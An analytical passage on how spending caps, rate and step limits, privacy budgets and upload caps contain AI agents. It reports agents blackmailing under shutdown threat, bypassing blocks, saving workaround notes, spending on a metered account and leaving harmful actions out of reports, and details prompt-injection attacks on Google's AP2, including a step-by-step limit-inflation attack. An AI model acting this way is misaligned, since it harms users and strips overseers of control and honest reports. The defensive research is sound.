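In AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, Google assumes that preventing prompt injection "is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. One threat it considers is planted text that makes an agent choose a malicious product or a bad deal. Google says that checking the conditions keeps the worst financial and logical impacts "strictly bounded".

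For money, this is the earlier bound *Q*·*h*ₘₐₓ, here the number of payments times the largest payment allowed. In the worked example, a user whose agent pays only once can lose at most $200, even if an attacker chooses the purchase. AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for not using one open mandate for several purchases at the same time, although it also treats that agent as a potential attacker. The companies that check payments may reject duplicates, but Google does not require them to. If five payments got through, the loss could reach $1,000.

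A budget is safer for repeated payments because the company checking them keeps a running total. Suppose an agent has a $1,000 budget and may make 12 monthly payments of up to $100.50 each (all figures from Google's examples). It could spend $1,206 if there were no budget, but the check would block a tenth payment of $100.50.

### Bad purchases within the limit

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether a seller's product description could change what an agent recommends. They built a shopping agent that follows AP2's process for a user who is present, and ran it on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

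With ordinary descriptions, the agent ranked suitable products first in all ten trials. After the researchers planted instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten. The ranking clearly went against the user's wishes, such as a preference for a certain brand, in six of these trials, and the product partly fitted the request in the other four.

The experiment used only one request and one model, and it measured rankings, not completed purchases. A user who is present could still reject the shoes. But if the user trusted the recommendation, AP2 would record a valid approval for a product the seller had chosen.

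Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in product descriptions. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) therefore also tests planted text that contains no instruction. The text makes a false claim about stock or about which product replaces another, to make a more expensive product seem like the right choice. A defense that separates data from instructions would not catch the claim, because it looks like ordinary product data.

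The table shows how often the claim worked on five of the models they tested.

| Model | Recommended the more expensive product |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

All 17 Google models in the test fell between 23.3% and 73.3%, and the more capable ones were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 5 usually declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, checked with the seller or suggested something else. A model can therefore resist this attack, but when many companies use a payment standard, no one can assume that all of them will choose such a model.

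The researchers also pasted their strongest claim into a chat with Google's own consumer assistant, which rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the claim. The protection therefore failed on text from a seller, who is a more likely attacker than the user.

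The harm to one shopper is usually modest. If someone wants a $120 jacket and sets a limit of $200, a seller who steers the agent to a $200 jacket costs the shopper an extra $80. If the seller sends nothing, the shopper loses $200. However, thousands of agents may read the same product page. If 10,000 of them each overpay by $30, the total is $300,000, although no agent has exceeded its user's limit.

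### Which changes a price limit can stop

AP2's conditions stopped some of the attacks. Louck and colleagues planted false claims that changed the details of a purchase, and collected the cases where this worked from 27 models. They then ran AP2's checks on these cases, with a list of allowed payees and a maximum price set.

| Effect of the planted text | Successful cases | Result of AP2's checks |
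|---|---:|---|
| Sent the payment to someone else | 634 | All blocked |
| Raised the price from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | All blocked |
| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | All allowed |
| Promoted a more expensive product | 567 | Blocked with a tight maximum, allowed with a generous one |

The payee list blocked every redirected payment, whatever the amount. The price limit blocked every inflated price because the researchers had set it at exactly $349. The inflated price was 15% higher, so a limit that allowed an extra 20% for tax and delivery would have let it through.

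Google's sample agent for users who are present leaves these conditions empty, which Louck and colleagues count as a gap in the protection. This partly follows from AP2's design, in which a user who is present approves the finished cart instead of setting conditions in advance. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the user reads the cart.

Louck and colleagues propose a defense called A-VIP, which records each product's price and seller when the agent displays it. A-VIP then rejects any cart that contains a product the agent did not display, a changed price or a different payee. This catches the added items that the price limit missed. But A-VIP accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had steered the agent's choice, because each contained a real product at its listed price.

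For such cases, A-VIP asks the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts. In a test on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, it asked for confirmation in all 16 where the user had not stated a budget and in none of the eight where they had.

Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic, because under the rule, a budget is permission to spend up to that amount. If the user in the jacket example had stated a budget of $200, the agent could have bought the more expensive jacket without asking.

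### How an agent's discretion helps attackers

A generous budget and a vague request both give an agent more freedom. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Pays the Price?* using StakeBench, a set of 264 attacks on agents that use a simulated online shop. They ran each attack three times on two browser agents, each tested with GPT-5 and with Gemini-2.5-Flash, for a total of 3,168 runs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action.

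When the attacker could only plant text in the shop, such as in reviews, between 42% and 69% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent and model. Attacks aimed at the user worked about half the time but disrupted the user's task in fewer than one run in five. Someone who receives the product they ordered may have no reason to suspect that the agent also posted their address in a public review.

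To measure the effect of discretion, the researchers tested one attack in which a planted review tries to make the agent buy a different product. In the full request, the user allowed the agent to complete the purchase with the account's saved details and said time was short. The researchers then removed each of these parts in turn.

| Request | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---:|---:|
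| Full request | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| Without permission to complete the purchase | 66.0% | 22.2% |
| Without time pressure | 61.1% | 29.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more discretion gives an attacker more opportunity. The results fit that explanation, but the disruption figures suggest another. With the shorter requests, the agent may have completed fewer purchases of any kind, including the ones the attacker wanted. The comparison also covers only one type of attack.

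A second comparison supports their conclusion more directly. When the attacker's product belonged to the category the user had asked for, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other. When it belonged to a different category, the figures fell to 31% and 28%. Attacks therefore work best when the attacker's product resembles the one the user wanted, and a price limit is less useful in such cases because similar products often have similar prices.

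Product pictures can also influence an agent's choice. In a small experiment with three packs of a soft drink, the researchers added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular pack and changed nothing else. Agents then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also gave it a low rating, they chose it 23% of the time.

A user can reduce this discretion with a qualitative guard that names the exact product. If an open checkout mandate allows only one model of shoe, the shop's check should reject any other model, even a cheaper one. Such a guard doesn't suit someone who wants the agent to compare products.

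A limit on quantity helps against some of the attacks in StakeBench. In one, a planted review makes the agent place three separate orders for the same product instead of one. A limit of one order per task would stop the second and third.

Other attacks harm people whom the user's limits were never meant to protect. A false review can make an agent remove a rival seller's product from the cart. The rival loses a sale, but a spending cap does not apply because the user has spent nothing. Attacks aimed at sellers succeeded in 60% of runs with one agent and 57% with the other, more often than those aimed at users.

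### A $50 instruction and an $80 limit

A limit gives little protection if an attacker can influence its value. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrated this in a test system for AP2 version 0.2. A user wants one camera for no more than $50 and will be away when the agent buys it. The attack works as follows:

1. The shopping agent has a helper that compares the draft mandate with the user's request and reports any differences. Someone has changed the helper's instructions, so it now accepts differences that appear to have a good reason.
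2. The seller's terms claim that a $50 purchase may require permission to spend up to $80. The seller's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and does not name a payee.
3. The agent copies this information into the mandate, which now permits a payment of $80 to anyone.
4. The helper accepts the seller's explanation and does not warn the user.
5. The user sees the $80 limit, along with the explanation, and approves it.
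6. The seller charges $80 for the camera, and the agent signs the payment.

All the signatures are valid, and the payment passes the check because $80 is within the approved limit. The user pays $30 (60%) more than they intended. Because the mandate names no payee, the agent could also have sent the money to someone other than the seller.

This attack works only if the helper is already too lenient, the seller controls both the terms and the price tool, and the user approves a screen that shows the wrong limit. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public version of AP2 was available, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. They identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk. This attack combines three of those eight.

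They propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and refuse to sign if it exceeds the user's own limit. It should also refuse a mandate without a payee restriction unless the user has explicitly agreed to leave it out. This works only if the trusted surface gets the $50 limit directly from the user, for example through a form, because a manipulated agent could report the limit as $80.

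Two of the other demonstrations also change information that AP2's protection depends on. In one, a fraudster with a stolen card uses their own agent to attach a false low-risk rating to a payment. The companies checking the payment trust the rating and skip an extra identity check. In the other, an attacker makes the agent fall back to the first version of AP2 without anyone noticing. That version lacks the newer protection against reusing a mandate, so the attacker may be able to increase the number of payments.

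A limit can also be wrong by accident. AP2 defines the largest permitted payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the figure as 100.50. If one program writes a $50 limit as 5,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the agent can spend $5,000.

### Leaks that cost no money

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from giving away information. Before it can pay, AP2's sample shopping agent asks the company holding the user's payment details which cards are available, identifying the user by email address. Louck and colleagues planted text in a product description that made the agent ask about another customer's cards as well.

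This worked in 45 of 50 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in Google's sample agents. The researchers had improved the wording over three rounds, which raised the success rate against the same model from 32% to 60% and then to 90%. A low success rate for one version of an attack is therefore weak evidence of how well the next version will work.

AP2's conditions cannot prevent this leak, because the agent requests the card details before any mandate exists. A limit of one request per purchase might block the request about the other customer. But if the agent made that request first, it would use up the limit and block the legitimate request, as in Dongol's Budget Race.

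The leak is less serious than the success rate may make it seem. It reveals a short description of a card, such as its brand and last four digits, but not the full number. All the customers in the experiment were fictional. Google accepted the researchers' report as a bug of moderate severity.

The company holding the card details could fix the problem with a qualitative guard that allows only questions about the logged-in customer. A-VIP uses a stricter qualitative guard, removing the email address from the agent's request so that the agent cannot name another customer.

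Debi and colleagues tried a similar attack in which a malicious user asked the agent directly for other customers' data. The agent revealed such data in two of ten trials and made partial attempts to get it in three more.

An attacker may not need to plant any text if an agent obeys whoever contacts it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to email, a chat service, files and a command line. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had an owner but also did most of what other people asked, unless a request looked obviously suspicious.

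One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, for a list of recent emails. Ash sent a file with the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the contents, Ash sent another file with the full text of nine unrelated emails. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how often agents behave this way.

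A limit on the number of files Ash could send would have counted only two files. A limit of ten email records a day for each person would have worked better, because the researcher would have needed 13 days to get the whole list. But even the first ten records might have included the one an attacker wanted. If the program around the model had checked who was asking and released emails only to the owner, the researcher would have received none.

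## Agents that pursue a harmful goal or work around a limit

An agent can do harm within its limits, or find a way past them, without anyone tricking it. In a few experiments, agents did so to protect their own goals. More often, an agent was trying to finish an ordinary task and something blocked it. Such an agent isn't trying to do harm, but it also doesn't repeat one action the way an agent stuck in a loop does, so it is hard to class as either an accident or an adversary.

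### A single blackmail email

In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4 model in a simulated company before releasing it. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model was most likely to misbehave when it faced replacement or its assigned goals conflicted. In one run, it read internal emails suggesting the company would shut it down, then threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

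Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios. That rate comes from situations the researchers built to put pressure on the model, so it doesn't show how often an agent in a real company would do the same. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) looks back on the study for Anthropic and reports only that models "sometimes" took such actions.

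A quota of one email a day would have allowed the threat, because a threat takes only one email, and the agent could have carried it out with the next day's email. A list of allowed recipients would probably not have helped either, because an agent that handles a company's mail must be able to write to its executives. A guard would have had to judge the email's content to block the threat.

A model may recognize these experiments as tests, which makes the results less reliable. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it withheld the model's full results on an expanded version of the scenarios. Willison quotes the explanation from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its report on the model's abilities and risks. The tests were variants of only three "exotic" stories, about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, Haiku 4.5 often remarked that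 it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on these tests, with no blackmail. Anthropic attributes the original behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, and says it has greatly improved its safety training. But Anthropic did not trust the results of Haiku 4.5, the first of these models, and a model that recognizes a test can pass it without being safer. The earlier failures are also open to doubt, since Claude Opus 4 may have blackmailed the executive partly because the scenario resembled a story in which an AI would do so.

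A follow-up on Anthropic's research blog describes less dramatic misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript or coaching a person to act on the agent's behalf. None of these requires many actions, and an agent can falsify a record with a single change.

### A single false police tip

An agent can also deceive people in a single action without any harmful goal. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set up an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page did not describe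 a suspect.

The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

A limit of one form per website would not have stopped the model from sending the tip to the police. Anthropic's qualitative rules did not stop it either. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. These rules were also only instructions, so the model had to decide whether the tip counted as destructive. A program that blocked all form submissions would have prevented the tip without having to make that judgment.

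Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with three other kinds of behavior: Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. The company considers the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

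### When an error blocks the task

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents respond to ordinary errors in harmful ways. It defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behavior that follows a harmless error, with no attacker present. The agents had simple tasks, such as summarizing a file or analyzing data at a web address. The researchers ran them in an environment that could simulate seven kinds of error, and also ran the same tasks without errors.

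The study used five agent systems (the programs around the model) and nine models. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.85%) contained at least one behavior of medium or high severity. The table covers 1,920 of these runs and leaves out 80 from a small trial with Claude Code.

| Error | Runs | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---:|---:|
| A website refuses requests because of a rate limit | 180 | 91.7% |
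| A file requires administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| A file on the computer is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| The agent lacks permission to read a file | 180 | 80.0% |
| A web address does not exist | 840 | 69.5% |
| A web page arrives without the requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
| A program lacks a component it needs | 180 | 10.6% |

Missing web addresses account for almost half of these runs but hardly distort the overall rate, which would be about 62% if each type of error counted equally. The differences between types matter more, because agents seldom caused trouble when a program lacked a component but usually did when something denied them access.

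The harmful behaviors included searching far beyond the task, contacting strangers, getting around access controls, disclosing private content and making false claims about the results. Agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviors out of their final reports to the user. Even among the behaviors that succeeded, they left out 41%.

A language model graded the runs. Human experts agreed with 96.5% of its labels for the type of behavior and 89.2% of its severity ratings. On a sample of 150 runs, a second model from another company agreed 82% of the time on whether a meltdown had occurred. The most useful check was on 406 successful runs without an error. The grader found one behavior of medium severity in them and none of high severity, which suggests that the errors set off the meltdowns.

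The 65% figure is still not a rate of serious damage, because an agent could receive a medium rating for drafting an email to a stranger without sending it, or for advising the user to loosen a file's permissions. The researchers also chose errors that were likely to lead an agent to act this way, and companies have since released newer models.

Some consequences were real, however. While the researchers were preparing the study, an agent looked for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website, then found the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One file was a well-known set of safety tests, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. The agent had only been reading files, which would not normally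 trigger a spending cap.

### When the error is a rate limit

The rate-limit error had the highest rate of meltdowns, and it is the most relevant to quantitative guards because the limit itself was the obstacle. The table shows what four agent systems did when a website refused their requests. It includes only behavior of medium or high severity. Each system used GPT-5 and had 18 runs.

| Agent system | Tried to get around the limit | Searched widely for another copy | Contacted an outsider or prepared to | Made a false or unsupported claim |
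|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HAL Generalist Agent | 17 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Magentic-One | 14 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Claw Code | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 |

In total, the agents tried to get around the limit in 44 of 72 runs, or 61%. The same model tried in almost every run with HAL but in only 2 of 18 with Codex, so the program around the model strongly affects how often this happens. However, Codex made a false or unsupported claim in 14 of its 18 runs, a category that includes invented summaries and unfounded statements that a file does not exist. An operator who looked only for workarounds would have missed these claims.

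In one run, Magentic-One kept receiving refusals from a website that held the data it needed. It tried an internet archive, search engines and an outside service that fetches pages for users. It then opened the site owner's résumé, found an email address and wrote to the owner to ask for the data. The experiment's email tool only simulated sending, but with a real one, the agent could have sent this request under a quota of one email.

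Jha and colleagues' count of 44 includes both agents that repeatedly sent the refused request, which is an ordinary loop, and agents that tried to reach the page another way. The website's limit holds against the loop, because it refuses each repeat, but it may not hold against an agent that tries another path. The website, rather than the agent's operator, also set this limit, and an agent might be more likely to obey an operator's limit.

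The researchers also examined whether a step limit set by the operator would have prevented the meltdowns. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with meltdowns were longer on average than runs without them, so stopping long runs seemed promising.

| Step limit | Meltdowns prevented | Successful error-free runs cut short |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 35.5% |
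| 10 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

A limit of ten steps would have cut short about one in ten successful runs and still allowed four in five meltdowns. A limit of 50 steps would cut off nearly all of a very long loop, but it would have prevented at most about 5% of the meltdowns. A separate limit for each task might do better, since some tasks take longer than others, but the operator would have to know in advance how long each one should take.

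### Pressure to keep going

In the trial with Claude Code, the researchers tested whether an instruction to persist makes meltdowns worse. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 normally and in a mode that pushes the agent to continue until it reaches a stated goal. The grader found 39 behaviors of medium or high severity in the normal runs, of which 26 succeeded, and 52 in the persistent runs, of which 35 succeeded. Each condition had only 40 runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

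Prompting an agent to keep trying can lead it to work around a limit. In one run, an agent was looking for data that had never existed. It found that its network blocked the website it needed, recorded this in a file for future sessions and stopped. A persistence mode then prompted it to try again. This time it got around the block and added working instructions for doing so to the file. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions.

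If a later session had read those instructions, it could have passed the same block on its first attempt, though the researchers did not test this. Limits usually reset between sessions but the agent's notes remain, so a limit on each session may not stop the agent from reusing what it learned about getting past a guard.

### A session that moved to a metered account

A user's report suggests that agents may also continue past a limit on their own use. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user dev112 describes dividing a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions in July 2026. Each session ran on a subscription and had instructions to keep working until its share was complete. According to the user, after one session reached the subscription's usage limit, the work continued through scripts that the agent had written, which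 called OpenAI's models on a separate account that charged per request.

The agent could use that account because the account's key was in a settings file in the working folder. On 19 July, the account recorded 1,917 requests at a cost of about $453, or 24 cents each. It automatically recharged from the user's card three times that day, for a total of $329.25. The user had set a spending limit of $600, but the month's bill came to $812.47, so the limit seems to have worked only as an alert. The scripts could also call Google's models, and Google charged the user too, but the user could not tell how much of that bill came from the agent.

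The subscription limit blocked the session it covered, but finishing the work there would have cost nothing extra because a subscription has a fixed price. If the user's account is right, the limit prevented no spending and instead moved the work to a place where every request cost money.

The evidence in the post leaves the order of events unclear. The user cites line numbers from the session's log that put the first script at the very beginning and the message about the usage limit at the end. The agent may therefore have been using the metered account before it reached the limit. In that case, the agent was not reacting to the limit, which did not cover a second route that was already open.

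The user calls this "competent pursuit of the goal I had given it", not a malfunction. The instructions had forbidden the agent to use ChatGPT's website but had not mentioned the paid account. Another forum member blamed a gap in governance, because access to the key had in effect become permission to spend. That seems fair, although most people would expect an employee who found a company credit card to ask before using it.

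The user also compares the bill with a much more serious incident that month, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outage caused by overload exposed part of the activity, which later resumed.

### Are these agents faulty?

The evidence suggests that the persistent agents were faulty rather than hostile. When Jha and colleagues removed the error, the harmful behavior almost disappeared, whereas removing an obstacle would give an adversary more freedom to do harm. In the forum case, the money also paid for videos the user had requested, and a thief with the same key would have had no reason to pay for them.

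Anthropic similarly says that in incidents where Claude took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises, the models kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, sometimes tried to end the task, and did not hide evidence. It considers such harmful actions unlikely in ordinary use.

But a faulty agent may recognize that it could do real harm and act anyway. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the record of one incident, edited to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic calls the behavior misaligned. An agent that acts this way may not aim to cause harm, but it accepts the risk to finish its task.

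### Or do they optimize against the guard?

An agent's motives may not matter to how well a limit contains it. An agent that tries one route after another until it finds one the limit does not cover is doing what makes an attacker hard to contain, even if it is only trying to get a data file.

Results across OpenAI's models support this reading. Five of the 13 harmful behaviors, including getting around remote access controls, became steadily more common as the models became more capable. The skill that helps an agent overcome a real obstacle also helps it overcome a deliberate limit, so this problem, unlike most software faults, can become more common as the product improves. Telling the model to think for longer did not reduce meltdowns either.

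The unreported behavior is weaker evidence, because an agent that leaves half of its harmful actions out of its report may be summarizing carelessly rather than hiding them. If concealment were a skill, more capable models might report less, but the share reported did not fall steadily. GPT-5 reported 74% of the harmful actions it carried out, GPT-5.2 reported 42% and GPT-5.4 reported 44%.

People often infer motives from such behavior anyway. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) discusses users who accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning projects, and suggests that unwanted initiative can look like sabotage. The users had some reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic had once planned to weaken an earlier model's help with AI development without telling users, and withdrew the plan after criticism. Breunig also argues that a model's apology is not evidence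 of anything. If so, the written "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database isn't evidence of why it did so.

### Aim and response to a limit

As the table shows, an agent's aim and its response to a limit can vary separately, so accident and adversary are not two ends of a single range.

| | Does not look for a way around the limit | Looks for a way around the limit |
|---|---|---|
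| **No harmful aim** | The accounting agent that kept retrying a failed tool | The agents that tried other routes to a rate-limited website |
| **Harmful aim** | The blackmail email, which fits within any usable quota | The attacker who kept false pH readings just below the alarm threshold |

Both differences vary in degree: an agent may try two other routes or 50, and it may ignore a small risk of harm or accept a large one. A harmful aim raises the harm of each permitted action, so the limit can fail to protect anyone even if the agent never exceeds it. Looking for a way around the limit raises the number of actions, because some of them aren't counted.

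When an agent with no harmful aim escapes a limit, the loss often stops once the agent finishes its task. If the forum user's agent had finished its videos, it would have had no reason to keep spending. An agent with an impossible task, as in the case of the data file that never existed, has no such stopping point.

A simple calculation shows how persistence can substitute for an attacker's knowledge. Suppose an agent could continue its work by many different routes, and each has a 5% chance of being one that the operator's limit does not cover. If these chances are independent, an agent that tries *n* routes finds at least one gap with this probability:

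chance of finding a gap = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

An agent that tries one route has a 5% chance of finding a gap. With 20 routes the chance is 64%, and with 60 it is 95%. More capable models are likely to think of more routes to try. A loop that repeats the same request a thousand times has still tried only one route. An attacker who already knows the gap needs only one attempt. A persistent agent doesn't need to know anything about the guard, but it needs many attempts, so a step limit has some value against it. If the limit stops the agent after three routes, its chance of finding a gap is 14%.

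## Limits that hold against an adversary

If every route to a harm counts toward the same limit, an agent can't get around the limit by finding another route. In that case, even an attacker who knows the limit and deliberately picks the worst permitted actions can do only as much harm as the limit allows, and sometimes the operator can accept that amount. The last step of the claim about quantitative guards, that they don't constrain deliberate choices, is therefore too strong.

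### When a total holds

A thief who fully controls the invented online shop's agent can take at most $2,000 a day, in 50 refunds of $40. The shop can rely on that figure under these conditions:

- It knows the most harm that one counted unit, here a refund, can do.
- The thief can't get a fresh allowance by opening more accounts, or do the same harm through something the limit doesn't count.
- Someone reviews the total before many days' allowances add up.

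Suppose the shop limited each customer to two refunds a day rather than capping the agent's total. A thief with 1,000 fake customer accounts could then take $80,000 in a day without any account exceeding its limit. If the agent could also issue gift vouchers and the limit covered only refunds, the thief would ask for vouchers instead.

Time is the easiest condition to overlook, because a daily quota resets every midnight. A thief who takes $2,000 a day has $14,000 if someone checks after a week, but $60,000 if nobody checks for a month. A more patient thief might hide ten false refunds a day among the honest ones, taking only $400 a day. That could go unnoticed for much longer, and after 150 days the total would also be $60,000.

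### Password guesses

Banks usually block a card after three wrong PINs. There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, so if a bank picks them at random, a thief with a stolen card has a 0.03% chance of guessing the right one in three tries. This limit bounds the chance of a loss but not its size, because one correct guess lets the thief empty the account. If the account holds $5,000, the expected loss is $1.50.

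The limit works because a wrong guess reveals very little. In Dongol's newsletter example, 20 yes-or-no answers reveal a six-digit code because each answer can rule out half of the remaining codes. A guess is also a yes-or-no question, but a wrong one rules out only one of the million possible codes, so 20 guesses have only a 0.002% chance of success. Whether a limit of 20 questions protects the code therefore depends on what the attacker may ask.

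This protection is weaker when people choose their own PINs. If a tenth of customers used one of three popular PINs, a thief who tried those three would succeed 10% of the time, over 300 times as often as with random PINs.

Attackers can also spread their guesses over many accounts. Someone who tries one common password on each of 100,000 accounts makes at most one wrong guess per account, so a limit on each account never takes effect. If one account in 1,000 uses that password, the attacker gets into 100 accounts. To catch this, a service also has to count failed logins across all its accounts.

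If attackers steal the file that a service checks passwords against, they can guess on their own computer, where the service can't limit their attempts. At a billion guesses a second, they could try all 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters in three and a half minutes.

A limit that resets too quickly also fails. At ten guesses an hour, an attacker could try every four-digit PIN in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A bank can prevent this by keeping the card blocked until the customer proves who they are.

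### The privacy budget

Some organizations answer statistical questions about confidential records. Suppose an attacker asks a company's health database how many employees have diabetes, then how many other than Alice do. If the answers are 40 and 39, Alice has diabetes. A quota of two questions would allow this, and even a quota of one would not protect Alice from someone who already knew which other employees had diabetes.

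Differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau used to protect results of the 2020 census, adds random noise to the answers. Its definition compares two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure *M* for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible answers:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

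Here exp(ε) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power ε. With ε = 0.1, changing Alice's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. For a count of people, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, so an answer at ε = 0.1 is typically off by about ten people, which is enough to hide the difference between 40 and 39.

Each further answer reveals a little more. If two answers have independent noise and losses of ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of getting a particular pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing Alice's record multiplies the first by at most exp(ε₁) and the second by at most exp(ε₂). Together, that makes at most:

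exp(ε₁) · exp(ε₂) = exp(ε₁ + ε₂)

So the losses add up, even if the attacker chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, because the limit on the second factor applies to every question they could ask. The operator can therefore cap the total loss, and this cap is called a privacy budget. With a budget of 1, the system answers ten questions at ε = 0.1 each and refuses the eleventh.

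The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every record except Alice's. If they start out thinking she is equally likely to have diabetes or not, they can be at most 52.5% sure after one answer at ε = 0.1, and at most 73% sure after ten, whichever questions they choose. The noise limits what each answer can reveal, and the budget stops the attacker from asking the same question thousands of times and averaging out the noise.

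The privacy budget has to be set for the data as a whole, not for each user. If ten analysts each have a budget of 1 and share their answers, the total loss is 10, and they could be up to 99.995% sure about Alice without violating the guarantee. Resetting one analyst's budget every morning gives the same total after ten days. Unlike a spending cap, this budget can't start afresh each month, because the attacker still has the earlier answers.

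This protection makes answers less accurate. To answer 100 questions with a budget of 1, the system must add noise of about 100 people to each count. That hardly matters for a large city, but it makes the answers useless for a company with 200 employees. The protection also doesn't work for a support agent looking up Alice's order, because the noise would hide the information the agent needs.

### Outbound data limits

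Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a cap on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the cap is 1 GB a day. An attacker with full control of those computers would still need 1,000 days to copy the weights. The cap works because a thief needs most of the file before any of it is much use, so each gigabyte can do little harm. The same cap would not protect a 256-bit encryption key, which is only 32 bytes long and can be sent out at once.

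But a developer can't set the cap below the amount of data it sends to customers. In *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimate very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day. A cap that left room for this text would let an attacker copy 1 TB of weights in about one day. A commenter on their post put both the daily text from a data center and the size of the weights at 1 to 10 TB, which doesn't change the estimated copying time much.

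Rinberg and colleagues therefore looked for ways to shrink the text before it leaves, so the developer could lower the cap. The table applies their results to 1 TB of text a day and 1 TB of weights.

| How the answers leave | Size compared with the original text | Cap needed per day | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncompressed | 100% | 1 TB | 1 day |
| Compressed with a language model | 18% | 180 GB | 6 days |
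| Compressed with a model adapted to the topic | 9% | 90 GB | 11 days |
| Shortened by the model, then compressed | 3% | 30 GB | 33 days |
| Reduced to ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.4% | 0.6 to 4 GB | 250 to 1,667 days |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the researchers tested the methods on different kinds of text, from everyday chats to mathematics problems. Only the last method allows a cap as low as 1 GB a day. A small model outside the protected computers drafts an answer, asks the large model inside them ten yes-or-no questions, and then revises its draft. Only the ten replies have to leave the protected computers. The method closed between 7% and 72% of the gap between the two models, depending on the test, and Rinberg and colleagues say it is not ready for use.

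Even a loose cap makes theft harder to hide. An attacker who used the whole daily cap would block every customer's answers for the rest of the day, which somebody would surely notice. One who took only 5% of a 1 TB cap each day would need 20 days to steal 1 TB, which would give the developer's security staff time to find the leak. Rinberg and colleagues describe the cap as a way to give defenders more time to detect and respond to theft.

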